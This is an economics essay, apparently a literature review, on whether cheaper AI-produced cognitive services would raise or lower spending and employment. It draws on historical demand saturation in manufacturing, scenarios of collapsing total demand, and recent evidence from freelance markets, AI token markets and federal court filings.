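To separate the income and price effects, Boppart compared richer and poorer households in the same period, who face similar prices. Buying a car makes a household's spending and its goods share jump in the same quarter, so Boppart also used yearly income to predict spending. The estimate for *a* was slightly above 0.2, which leaves about 0.4 for *b*. Some of *b* is an income effect, because cheaper goods make people richer. After correcting for this, with goods at 45% of spending, each effect explains about half of the annual fall in the goods share.

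Part of the disagreement comes from the number of sectors. Boppart groups food with manufactured goods, so his results do not show shifts from one to the other, which are almost entirely an income effect. But this cannot be the main reason, because when Comin and colleagues looked at the United States alone and merged agriculture with manufacturing, price effects still accounted for only 26%.

The shape of the demand equation seems to matter more. In Boppart's model, the response to prices grows relative to the income effect as people get richer, whereas Comin and colleagues hold σ constant. They tested the effect of this difference by generating artificial data from their own model and fitting both models to it. Boppart's type of model gave prices four times as large a role as theirs did. The choice of equation can therefore produce the disagreement, but the test does not show which equation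 is right, because data generated from one model will naturally suit that model. For a rich country, prices plausibly explain between a quarter and a half of the past shift to services.

None of these percentages would apply to a sudden fall in the price of cognitive services, because they depend on how much prices and incomes changed in the past. At 1.6% a year, a relative price takes about 140 years to fall by 90%. If AI caused the same fall in ten or twenty years, price effects would be far larger relative to income effects than in any of the historical data.

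### Which AI-exposed services are luxuries

An income elasticity of 1.20 for services is a poor guide to demand for lawyers or programmers, because much of what households spend on services goes to shelter, electricity and restaurant meals. Comin and colleagues separated housing, including utilities, from other services. The income parameter exceeded manufacturing's by 0.94 for housing and by 0.75 for the other services. Housing is therefore not the only reason services look like a luxury, but the remaining category is still very mixed.

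They also estimated income parameters for nine sectors across countries, again using employment.

| Sector | All countries | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 2.17 | 2.36 |
| Trade, hotels and restaurants | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Public utilities | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| Transport, storage and communications | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Community, social and personal services | 1.18 | 0.85 |
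| Construction | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Manufacturing | 1 | 1 |
| Mining | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Agriculture | 0.32 | 0.00 |

These are values of ε, not elasticities. With σ at 0.10 in this version, doubling real consumption at constant prices roughly doubles employment in finance, insurance and real estate relative to manufacturing. Employment in community, social and personal services rises by about 12% relative to manufacturing, but in OECD countries it falls by about 9%.

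Finance is the most AI-exposed sector in the table and has the highest income parameter, but this may not mean that demand for cognitive work will rise with income. The sector includes real estate, and housing is a luxury in the household estimates. Firms also buy a lot of finance and insurance, so employment there can grow for reasons unrelated to household tastes. The estimates leave out government services, which in many countries include most schools and hospitals.

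Aguiar and Bils (2013), in *Has Consumption Inequality Mirrored Income Inequality?*, used American household surveys from 1994 to 1996 to estimate an Engel curve for each of 20 spending categories, adjusting for age, household size and the number of earners. They wanted to know whether the gap in living standards between rich and poor had widened. Rich households underreport their spending, but if they shift their spending towards luxuries faster than poor households do, their total consumption is probably growing faster.

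Entertainment is one of the clearest luxuries in Aguiar and Bils's data. Between the early 1980s and 2008–2010, the richest fifth of households raised their spending on entertainment by 25% relative to food at home. Aguiar and Bils inferred from the Engel curves that these households' total spending had risen by 18%, which implies that the elasticity of entertainment is about 1.4 higher than that of food. The American Economic Association's summary of the study also lists education and domestic services as luxuries, while spending on groceries and utilities grows much less as families get richer.

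Medical care is harder to classify. In Chai's table its income elasticity is 0.33 in the United States, 0.15 in France, 1.28 in Canada and 1.53 in Norway. These differences are probably too large to reflect how much people value health. They may arise because household budgets show only part of medical spending, and that part varies with the insurance system. Aguiar and Bils note that the American survey counts premiums and out-of-pocket payments but not what insurers, employers or the government pay. A country could therefore spend a growing share of its income on health as it gets richer, even if such data show a low elasticity.

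The same caution applies to education, since household budgets leave out tax-funded schools. If richer families spend a larger share of their budgets on tuition and private lessons, that is evidence only about the teaching people pay for themselves.

Chai finds no clear evidence that services have higher income elasticities than goods. In the American figures, transport (2.34), durable goods (1.59) and clothing (1.33) all rank above recreation (1.16). Housing is a necessity at 0.52, contrary to what Comin and colleagues found. Because housing is the largest item in most budgets, this disagreement alone could determine whether services as a whole look like a luxury.

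None of these tables lists legal advice, accounting or software separately, and households buy too little of them directly for us to learn much about demand for them from broad spending categories. Comin and colleagues checked indirectly by tracing each household purchase back to the industries that contributed to it, so that the price of a car, for example, includes some payment for services. On this measure, the income parameter for services was still 0.64 above that for manufacturing. Richer households therefore seem to use relatively more service work even when the services inside other products are counted, but the calculation does not distinguish legal services from road haulage.

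On this evidence, entertainment and privately paid education are luxuries, and finance probably is too. Whether medicine is a luxury depends on who pays for it. For law, accounting and software, no guess is better supported than an income elasticity near 1.

### Income growth against a large price fall

In the example of the 90% price fall, cognitive services' share of spending falls from 30% to about 13.5% if σ is 0.5 and their income parameter is 0.65 above that of everything else. The 0.65 is the estimated gap between services and manufactured goods in the American household data. With no income effect, the share falls to 12%.

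Later income growth would raise the share again, but slowly. The price and income terms in the demand equation both contain 1 − σ, so σ cancels out when they offset each other exactly. Cognitive services regain their old share when real consumption, raised to the power of the income gap, equals 10. With a gap of 0.65, real consumption must grow about 35-fold, which takes 180 years at 2% a year. With a gap of 1.17, as for finance, insurance and real estate, it must grow about sevenfold, which takes a century.

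The distribution of the gains could also matter, since richer people spend a larger share of their money on luxuries. In Boppart's model this effect is small. If two households start with equal budgets and one ends up with three times as much as the other, while their total stays the same, goods' share of their combined spending falls by only about 2%, for example from 40% to 39%. That figure is for the broad split between goods and services, and the effect on a narrower category such as private tutoring could be much larger.

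Most of the new purchasing power would go to things other than cognitive services. If people who become richer spend as today's rich do, they will buy more entertainment, education and domestic help. AI could make much entertainment and teaching cheaper. With σ below 1, lower prices would reduce their share of spending, while rising income would increase it. Domestic help would become relatively more expensive, so both its price and rising income would increase its share.

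## When people have enough of a cheaper product

If people eventually have enough of a product, demand that was elastic at a high price becomes inelastic at a low one. A family with one washing machine, for example, has little use for a second, however cheap it is. An industry can therefore add workers for decades as its productivity rises and later lose them, even if the technology keeps improving at the same pace. The calculations so far have left out this change in demand by assuming that buyers respond to each price cut as readily as they did to the last one.

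### Cotton, steel and cars

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold. Consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the labour needed to make it more than tripled. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but most of the jobs disappeared. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same years, employment in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

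Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) attributes both the growth and the decline to a fall in the price elasticity of demand. His longer paper, *Automation and Jobs* (2017), describes the data, which cover cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles.

| Industry | Growth in output per hour | Price elasticity at the start | Price elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% a year, 1820–1995 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
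| Steel | 2.4% a year, 1860–1982 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% a year, 1910–2007 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The theories in the last two sections do not easily explain the period when manufacturing employment grew. In the second half of the nineteenth century, output per hour grew by 2.3% to 2.6% a year in corn, oats and wheat, and by about 3% in textiles and steel. If farm goods and manufactures were complements, workers should have moved towards farming, where productivity grew more slowly, but they moved into the mills. A low income elasticity can explain why cloth later took a smaller share of spending, but not why people bought so much more of it as they got richer in the nineteenth century.

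### A model with many uses

Bessen's model starts from Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that when stone gets cheaper, existing customers buy more, and other people start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. People buy a product for each use that is worth more to them than its price, so demand at price *p* is the number of uses worth more than *p*.

Competition keeps the price equal to labour cost, which is the wage divided by output per worker. For small changes, therefore,

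percentage change in jobs = (price elasticity − 1) × percentage rise in productivity

The elasticity itself depends on how many uses are worth about as much as the current price, compared with how many buyers already pay for:

price elasticity = *p* × *f*(*p*) ÷ (1 − *F*(*p*))

Here *f*(*p*) is the density of uses worth exactly *p*, and 1 − *F*(*p*) is the share of all uses worth more than *p*.

In a hypothetical city, people have 10,000 documents a week that they might want translated. The values of these translations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and translators earn $1,000 a week.

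| Price | Translations bought per week | Output per translator | Translators employed | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 1,000 | 11 | 90 | 9 |
| $80 | 2,000 | 12.5 | 160 | 4 |
| $50 | 5,000 | 20 | 250 | 1 |
| $20 | 8,000 | 50 | 160 | 0.25 |
| $10 | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 0.11 |
| $5 | 9,500 | 200 | 48 | 0.05 |

When the price falls from $90 to $80, the number of translations doubles and the city needs 70 more translators. When it falls from $10 to $5, translators become twice as productive but customers want only 500 more translations, so nearly half the translators lose their jobs.

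Bessen proves that the same thing happens if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution. In each case demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it. Jobs first grow and then shrink only if the price starts above that point. An industry whose customers already have most of what they want loses jobs from the beginning.

Faster technical progress creates jobs more quickly while demand is elastic and destroys them more quickly once demand becomes inelastic. In cotton, demand changed from elastic to inelastic at some point in a period of nearly two centuries. If AI cut the price of a translation from $90 to $9 in ten years, the number of translators in the example would rise from 90 to 250 and then fall to 82, and someone who trained during the boom could lose the job before middle age.

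The model assumes that people remain part of the work. If AI does a task without human help, more demand for that task creates no jobs. Bessen expected this to be rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation. Bessen also wrote in 2019 that AI still failed badly at many tasks people do, which is much less true now.

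### How well the model fits

Bessen measured demand per person in physical units (yards of cloth, tons of steel, numbers of cars and trucks), including net imports. His demand curve assumes that the values of different uses follow a lognormal distribution, and productivity is its only explanatory variable. In the model, demand depends on the price relative to the wage, which is how long someone has to work to buy, for example, a yard of cloth. Higher productivity reduces that time. Bessen also tested whether wages had a separate effect, but found none that was statistically significant.

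The curve explains at least 98% of the variation in demand per person in each industry. Multiplying the predicted demand by population and dividing by annual output per worker also reproduces the rise and fall of employment over long periods. The largest errors for cars are in the Depression, when the industry employed fewer people than predicted, and in the Second World War, when it employed more.

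The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because demand and productivity both rose for most of the period, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can follow such a trend even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Bessen's separate test of whether the elasticity changed is more informative, and it rejects a constant elasticity in all three industries. The exact elasticities are less certain, especially for the earliest years, and Bessen calls them very rough.

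Population growth also creates jobs in this calculation. An industry can keep hiring for some time after demand per person has become inelastic, because there are more customers each year. In countries with slow population growth, this would raise employment in cognitive services less than it did in American cotton mills.

### Imports, substitutes and the choice of industries

Between 1950 and 2011, textile mills lost 334,000 production jobs and steelmakers lost 450,000. Foreign competition accounts for some of these losses, but Bessen attributes 71% of those in textiles and 80% of those in steel to productivity growing faster than demand. For textile jobs lost after 1995, the share is only 35%.

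Most of the later damage to the American textile industry was indirect. Cloth imports equaled only about 9% of domestic production in 2005, but American clothing factories had lost much of their business to foreign factories, which bought their cloth abroad. Bessen's figures don't count the cloth in imported clothes, so the estimates stop in 1995 for textiles and in 1982 for steel. A cognitive service can lose jobs in the same way if its business customers move or close, even if nobody imports the service.

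The model also leaves out competition from close substitutes. American factories made 538,000 carriages, buggies and sulkies in 1914 and 34,000 in 1921. People still wanted transport, but they were buying cars. Bessen argues that substitutes mattered little in his three industries because cloth, steel and cars quickly overtook wool, iron rails and horse-drawn vehicles. His sample therefore includes only industries that displaced their substitutes. A sample that included carriage makers would contain industries that declined for reasons other than saturation, and perhaps some in which demand never became elastic.

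To test the idea more widely, Bessen looked at computer use in 227 industries between 1984 and 2007. Demand for manufactured goods was probably closer to saturation by then, so computers should have been worse for jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Average computer use went with employment growth that was about 1% a year faster outside manufacturing and about 3% a year slower within it. When Bessen allowed each industry its own underlying growth rate, the gap remained, but computer use went with slower job growth in both groups. The test supports a difference between the two groups but is poor evidence that computers created jobs in services.

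Bessen limited his forecast for AI to ten or twenty years. He thought demand for many financial and health services might be elastic now, but that a rapid fall in their cost could satisfy the unmet demand, after which employment would shrink as it did in steel.

### Ranked wants and new products

When people have enough of one product, they can spend more on others. Several economists have built theories on the idea that people satisfy their wants in order of priority. A poor household buys food, then clothes, and as it gets richer, a refrigerator, a car and foreign holidays. Once it has enough of one item, it moves on to the next. In a 2008 model by Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller, every new product starts as a luxury that only the rich can afford and becomes a necessity that everyone owns. Industries in the model rise and fall while the economy as a whole grows steadily.

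The process depends on new products. Luigi Pasinetti argued in 1981 that if productivity keeps rising while demand for each existing product levels off, an economy can keep everyone employed only by introducing new products or shortening working hours. Chai notes that the point at which people have enough of an existing product can also shift, because inventions change what they want from it, as happened with telephones. Companies have a reason to work on such inventions when their sales slow.

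Bessen doubts that ranked wants explain the history of particular industries. Consumption of cotton grew rapidly after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process arrived in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. Growth seems to have begun when a product became cheap rather than when people had enough of something else.

A second objection, that prices changed much more than incomes, is weaker than it seems. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. But in Bessen's own model the price equals the wage divided by output per hour, so if wages rose as much as income, cloth became about 27 times cheaper after inflation. Rising income and falling prices would then have mattered about equally. For steel, where output per hour rose about 100-fold and income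 17-fold, income would have mattered more.

If people satisfy their wants in order of priority, those who have all the legal advice and software they can use will spend what they save from lower prices on the next thing they want. If AI can also make that cheaply, its price and employment may follow the same course, but sooner.

### Rich households and exclusive goods

When rich households have enough of a cheaper product, they may next buy something that few other people buy. *The Innovation Engel Curve* (Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2026) studies this using 2.1 billion transactions by 604,499 American households from 2015 to 2019. It classes a company as a luxury firm if the top 1% of households by spending accounted for more than half of its sales. The top 1% spent 30% of their money at these firms, and everyone else spent less than 1% of theirs. The definition would produce some gap,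 but not necessarily one this large.

The researchers then matched the firms to US patents. Depending on the measure, the 1% of households with the highest incomes bought from firms that patented 22% to 35% less intensively than the firms other households bought from. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since a restaurant or a private school can improve a great deal without filing any.

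In their model, each household's satisfaction is

*γ* × log(mass-market goods) + (1 − *γ*) × log(exclusive goods)

but the amount of each mass-market good counts only up to a fixed ceiling. Below a certain income, households spend nearly all their money on mass-market goods and buy more of each as they get richer. Above it, they already have as much as they want of every mass-market good and put the rest of any additional income into exclusive ones, for which demand has no ceiling.

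Growth comes from companies inventing new mass-market products. When income shifts towards households above the ceiling, these companies sell less. They can charge higher prices because satiated customers barely react to price, but under the model's conditions the lost sales reduce profits by more than the higher prices raise them. Invention becomes less profitable, so fewer new products appear and growth slows. Making exclusive goods takes only labour, so workers also move into that sector, and mass-market companies have to pay higher wages.

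US growth per person fell from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s. Carvalho and colleagues attribute 40% of that decline, or about 0.2 percentage points, to rising inequality acting through this process. Their estimate depends on assuming that the number of exclusive products is fixed and that all growth comes from the mass market. If companies also invent things for the rich that later become cheap, as in the ranked-wants theories, inequality would reduce growth less.

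Total spending does not collapse in this model, because rich households always want more exclusive goods. Their demand for status could also prevent a collapse when machines make most other things.

### The argument that total spending could collapse

Carvalho and colleagues retell a story about Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union from 1946 to 1970. Reuther was touring an automated Ford engine plant when a manager asked how he would collect union dues from the machines. He replied that he was more worried about selling cars to them.

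In February 2026, the investment firm Citrini Research turned that worry into a financial scenario. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that lose sales buy more AI to protect their profits. Citrini says the scenario is not a prediction. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, likened the reaction to the essay to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

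Citrini Research emphasises how much the economy depends on professionals' spending. According to the essay, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Professionals have savings, so they would maintain their usual spending for two or three quarters before cutting back. After that they might struggle to pay mortgages that banks had considered safe.

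In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives a version of this scenario that, unlike the original, depends on people having enough of a product. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of nets and ladders. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over both fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island can sell only 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but no one would buy the rest.

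In the formal version, people consume a baseline amount whatever their income, plus a fraction of each additional dollar they earn. Economists call this fraction the marginal propensity to consume. With no investment, output equals consumption, so

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity)

average propensity = labour share × workers' propensity + (1 − labour share) × owners' propensity

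Imas sets the labour share at 60%, workers' propensity to consume at 0.9 and owners' at 0.2, which gives a weighted average of 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is then 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100.

AI cuts prices by 30% and reduces the labour share to 5%. The lower labour share reduces the average propensity to consume to 0.235. Because people already have most of what they want, lower prices raise baseline consumption only from 38 to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, so the economy shrinks by almost half even though it could produce far more than before.

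Imas doubts that this will happen, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. With these numbers, though, output falls if the labour share drops below about 57%. The labour share would have to fall much further for output to fall only if cheaper goods raised baseline consumption substantially. With a labour share of 5%, baseline consumption would have to double to keep output at 100.

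In the same example, output would also stay at 100 with a labour share of only 5% if owners spent 58 cents of each additional dollar instead of 20. Whether they would spend that much depends on whether there is anything more they want to buy.

### What happens to the money that owners save

The collapse depends mainly on the assumption that no one spends the money that owners save. If output stayed at 100 after the change, households would spend 63.5 and save 36.5. If companies borrowed all 36.5 and spent it on buildings and machines, output could stay at 100, however little the owners wanted to consume. Satiation explains why owners save so much, but their saving reduces output only if companies invest less than households would save at that level of output.

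Imas therefore adds investment to the model. Before AI, it makes up 15% of output. After the labour share falls to 5%, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to prevent a slump. He considers that unrealistic, so output drops to about 37 instead. But if the labour share fell only to 50%, by the same arithmetic investment would have to be about 21% of output, which is much easier to imagine. In Citrini Research's scenario, the labour share also falls by ten percentage points, from 56% to 46%.

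If people have enough, investment cannot make up for weak consumer demand forever, because companies build factories to sell what they make. But companies may need to spend heavily for some years to put AI to use. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply to the Citrini essay by the trading firm Citadel Securities, put spending on AI equipment and buildings at already about $650 billion a year, or 2% of GDP.

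Citadel Securities also objects that measured output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because everything an economy produces counts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. This accounting argument is a good answer to Citrini Research's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the wider economy. It does not answer Imas's model, in which output falls along with demand.

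### Falling prices

Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that the Citrini essay leaves out what happens to prices when intelligence becomes cheap. In the essay's own example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million the staff lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the company saves the rest. If competitors force the company to cut its prices, its customers can spend those savings on something else; otherwise, its shareholders can.

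Lower prices also make existing savings worth more. Economists call the resulting rise in spending the Pigou effect, and Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) predicts it will be large enough to support spending even by people who lose their jobs. That seems optimistic for people with few savings. But falling prices make debts harder to repay, and the households in Citrini Research's scenario owe $13 trillion on their mortgages. Repayment is less of a problem if only AI-made services become cheaper and wages elsewhere hold up than if prices and incomes fall across the economy.

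A shift of income from professionals to shareholders may also reduce spending less than it does in Imas's figures. In those figures, workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar, but well-paid lawyers and programmers probably spend less. Ninety cents is more plausible for the lower-paid workers whose wages could fall if displaced professionals compete for their jobs.

### Interest rates and government policy

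When people want to save more than companies want to invest, a central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. Citrini Research doubts this would work, because cheap credit would not make a dismissed product manager worth hiring again. But lower rates could create other jobs by raising investment.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model this choice. Workers in their model spend everything they earn, while owners also value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share as they get richer. Setting aside the cost of adjusting investment, output is

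(owners' consumption + investment) ÷ owners' share of income

If that share rises from 40% to 50%, owners' consumption and investment together must rise by a quarter to keep output the same. If the central bank does not react, they don't rise enough and the economy goes into a slump. If it sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom, at first because companies invest in automation and later because workers' consumption grows too.

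Automation creates two problems for the central bank. At first it reduces demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the bank has to tolerate more inflation to bring real wages down. Later, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, possibly to below zero, where ordinary rate cuts no longer work. Marginal Revolution argues that such a trap would require a miserable outlook for both investment and consumption, which is hard to imagine alongside rapid technical progress. Imas's satiated economy has that outlook, so the disagreement depends on whether people will find new things to want.

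When people have had enough of one product, they have usually found others to want. Keynes predicted in 1930 that productivity growth would reduce the working week to 15 hours by the early twenty-first century. Productivity did grow, but Citadel Securities points out that people mostly used the gains to consume more. Imas lists air conditioning, foreign travel and video games among the products that earlier generations did not know they wanted, and his later post *What will be scarce?* adds that demand for status is hard to satisfy at all. This history makes it unlikely that the rich would go for long without wanting more, but it does not show how quickly new wants would appear after a sudden loss of wages.

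Governments can also move income back to people who will spend it. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* argues that if AI did crash the economy, the remedies are already known. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which support workers' incomes and also help with inflation by reducing employers' costs. These measures need funding, and Citrini Research points out that the US government relies heavily on taxing wages. A commenter on *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* warns that AI companies may be able to avoid taxes more easily than employees can.

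Imas prefers a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does, partly because giving money only to people who spend it could lead to too little saving. He describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which workers' savings pay for the economy's machines. As durable software replaces programmers, wages fall and young people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, because the stock of physical capital has shrunk by 65%. With a higher saving rate, everyone ends up better off. A fund that owns shares and pays dividends would support consumption without reducing the capital stock.

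## How demand for cognitive services responds to lower prices

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain was burning more coal even though its steam engines needed less coal for the same work. Steam power had become so cheap that people kept finding new uses for it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and people often cite it in response to worries about AI and jobs. They argue that if cognitive services get cheaper, people will want so much more of them that lawyers and programmers will have as much work as before.

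The argument combines three predictions: people will use more of the cheaper service, spend more on it, and employ more people to provide it. Use nearly always rises. Spending rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, and even then, employment can fall if AI does most of the extra work.

Artificial light shows that heavy use of a service need not mean heavy spending on it. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle cites Nordhaus's estimates that people worked three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, and less than half a second by the late twentieth. People now use far more light, but electricity generation for all uses is only about 2% of British GDP. Printing, which replaced scribes who spent about two years on a manuscript, is 0.5%.

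### The market for AI itself

Suppliers usually charge businesses for AI by the token, which is a word or part of one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how token use responds to price, using data from OpenRouter. Several companies often sell access to the same openly available model on this marketplace, so they could compare prices while holding quality fixed. When a supplier cut its price by 1%, it sold about 1.1% more tokens.

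An elasticity of 1.1 would only just produce the Jevons paradox, and it overstates the elasticity of the whole market because some of the extra sales were taken from rivals offering the same model. Demirer and colleagues therefore see little scope for the paradox in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, also found demand inelastic overall, although the use of some cheap, fast models spread to many new tasks.

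Day-to-day price changes can't show what customers do when they have years to build products around cheap AI. In two years, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold. Customers mostly moved to better models instead of keeping the savings. The average price per token was fairly stable during 2025, while OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens. Spending must therefore have grown roughly as fast as use, though some of OpenRouter's growth probably came from customers who had previously bought AI elsewhere.

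Use per task has also grown. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) looks at coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. Between March and October 2026, their average request grew from 41,000 to 118,000 tokens while the price of AI of a given quality fell. Some estimates of the effect of price alone were positive and others were negative. Users sent their most complex work to the most capable models, so improvements in AI may have increased use more than lower prices did.

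### Software

Demirer and colleagues compared different uses of AI and found that programming used the most capable models. Programmers' willingness to pay for better AI suggests that they still want a lot of software they can't yet produce.

Direct estimates of the price elasticity of demand for software are scarce. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) instead asked the language model GPT-5.4 how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy within two to three years if its price fell by 10%. The model rated demand for the work of software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic, and demand for the work of firefighters among the least. Richmond combines these answers with measures of what AI can do and concludes that 12% of American jobs are in occupations that could grow because of AI.

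These elasticities are a language model's judgements, and they can be very inaccurate. For teachers, the model's answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, but a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) studies job postings on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. The table shows how the mix of postings changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

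| Type of work | Change in share of Upwork postings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | +1.38 |
| Quality-assurance testing | +0.58 |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.49 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | −0.14 |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

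Mobile development, testing, web development and small scripts together gained about half a percentage point, so demand shifted much more within software than towards it. Clients may now be making simple websites and scripts themselves while still paying people to build phone apps and test programs.

A category can gain share while its number of postings falls, and Upwork's total postings fell between 2023 and 2025. Project size also matters. Postings that involved AI offered fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings for the same kind of work in the same month. Clients may be spending what AI saves them on bigger projects, as the Jevons paradox would predict, or clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

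### Translation and writing

Machines now translate web pages and chat messages that nobody would have paid a translator to translate, so translation has surely grown, but translators have lost work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers studies of online freelance markets, including one that compared translators with web developers between May 2022 and October 2023. That study found that translators' earnings fell while their prices changed little. In writing and translation, the numbers of jobs and active freelancers both fell after ChatGPT appeared, and jobs fell faster.

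These studies measure how readily clients switch to a machine that does similar work for almost nothing. They don't measure the price elasticity of translation, because translators' own prices hardly moved. Those prices may also look steady because the mix of jobs changed. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research in which short jobs in writing and translation declined most. If the short, easy jobs disappear and the difficult ones remain, the average rate can stay the same even while the rate for any given job falls.

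Rates may fall further as more freelancers use AI themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, suggests that once clients know how quickly a job can be done with AI, they base the price on the shorter time. The freelancer then has to find more jobs to earn the same income.

Translation customers also seem satisfied with the quality they can already get. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers used less capable models for translation than for any other purpose that Demirer and colleagues list. They paid an average of $0.17 per million tokens they sent for translation, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting a website to rank higher in search results). A million tokens is several long novels' worth of text, and processing it already costs so little that a further price cut is unlikely to bring in many new customers.

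People have largely switched to doing writing work themselves with AI. Content writing and business writing made up about a quarter of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, but less than 2% of Upwork job postings. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, and over the next year their share fell by another 31%.

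Of 63 types of freelance work, 43 either lost share on Upwork and had relatively heavy ChatGPT use, or gained share and had relatively light use. Another six gained share despite heavy use, and 14 lost share despite light use, so clients' choices clearly depend on other things too.

Graphic design is a useful check on the elasticities in Richmond's report. The language model rated designers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, yet one of the freelance studies found that postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators became available. These findings can both be true, because a company may want ten times as many pictures when they are nearly free but can now make them without hiring a designer.

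### Freelancers and AI in company accounts

Payment records, unlike job postings, can show what companies bought instead of freelance work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses. It covers companies that paid for work through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, these marketplaces' share of the companies' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

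Stevens then compared companies by how heavily they had relied on freelancers. The most reliant quarter of companies spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. The next most reliant quarter spent 30 cents more.

These savings are probably overstated. Stevens does not observe what companies pay their own staff to set up and check the AI. The companies were chosen because they were buying freelance work in early 2022, so on average they would have bought less later even without AI, as their projects ended. The most reliant group had spent significantly more at the end of 2021, so its spending may already have been falling before ChatGPT. The 3-cent figure is also uncertain, since the separate estimates behind it, a fall of 15 percentage points and a rise of 0.8, imply about 5 cents.

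If companies got the same work done for 3 to 30 cents on the dollar and ordered no more of it, their demand was completely inelastic. But across the whole sample, AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so companies spent much more on AI and freelancers together than they had spent on freelancers alone. Some of this money probably replaced spending on employees or other software, and some companies build AI into products that they sell. Total spending on purchased cognitive services may well have risen as their price fell, as in the Jevons paradox, with the increase going to AI suppliers.

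### Legal work

Many people with a legal claim can't afford a lawyer. American law lets them represent themselves, and AI can now draft their complaints and motions at almost no cost. Federal courts therefore offer something close to a natural experiment on unmet need for legal help.

People without lawyers filed about 23,000 new federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. These counts come from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. The self-represented share of cases rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same increase in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings.

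Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that these data can't prove AI caused the increase. The state of the economy also affects how many people sue without a lawyer, and Shah and Levy relied partly on AI-text detectors, which are often wrong. But the share had been stable for many years before ChatGPT, and the increase was concentrated in cases that need formulaic documents, where AI drafting helps most. AI probably explains much of the rise, though nobody can say exactly how much.

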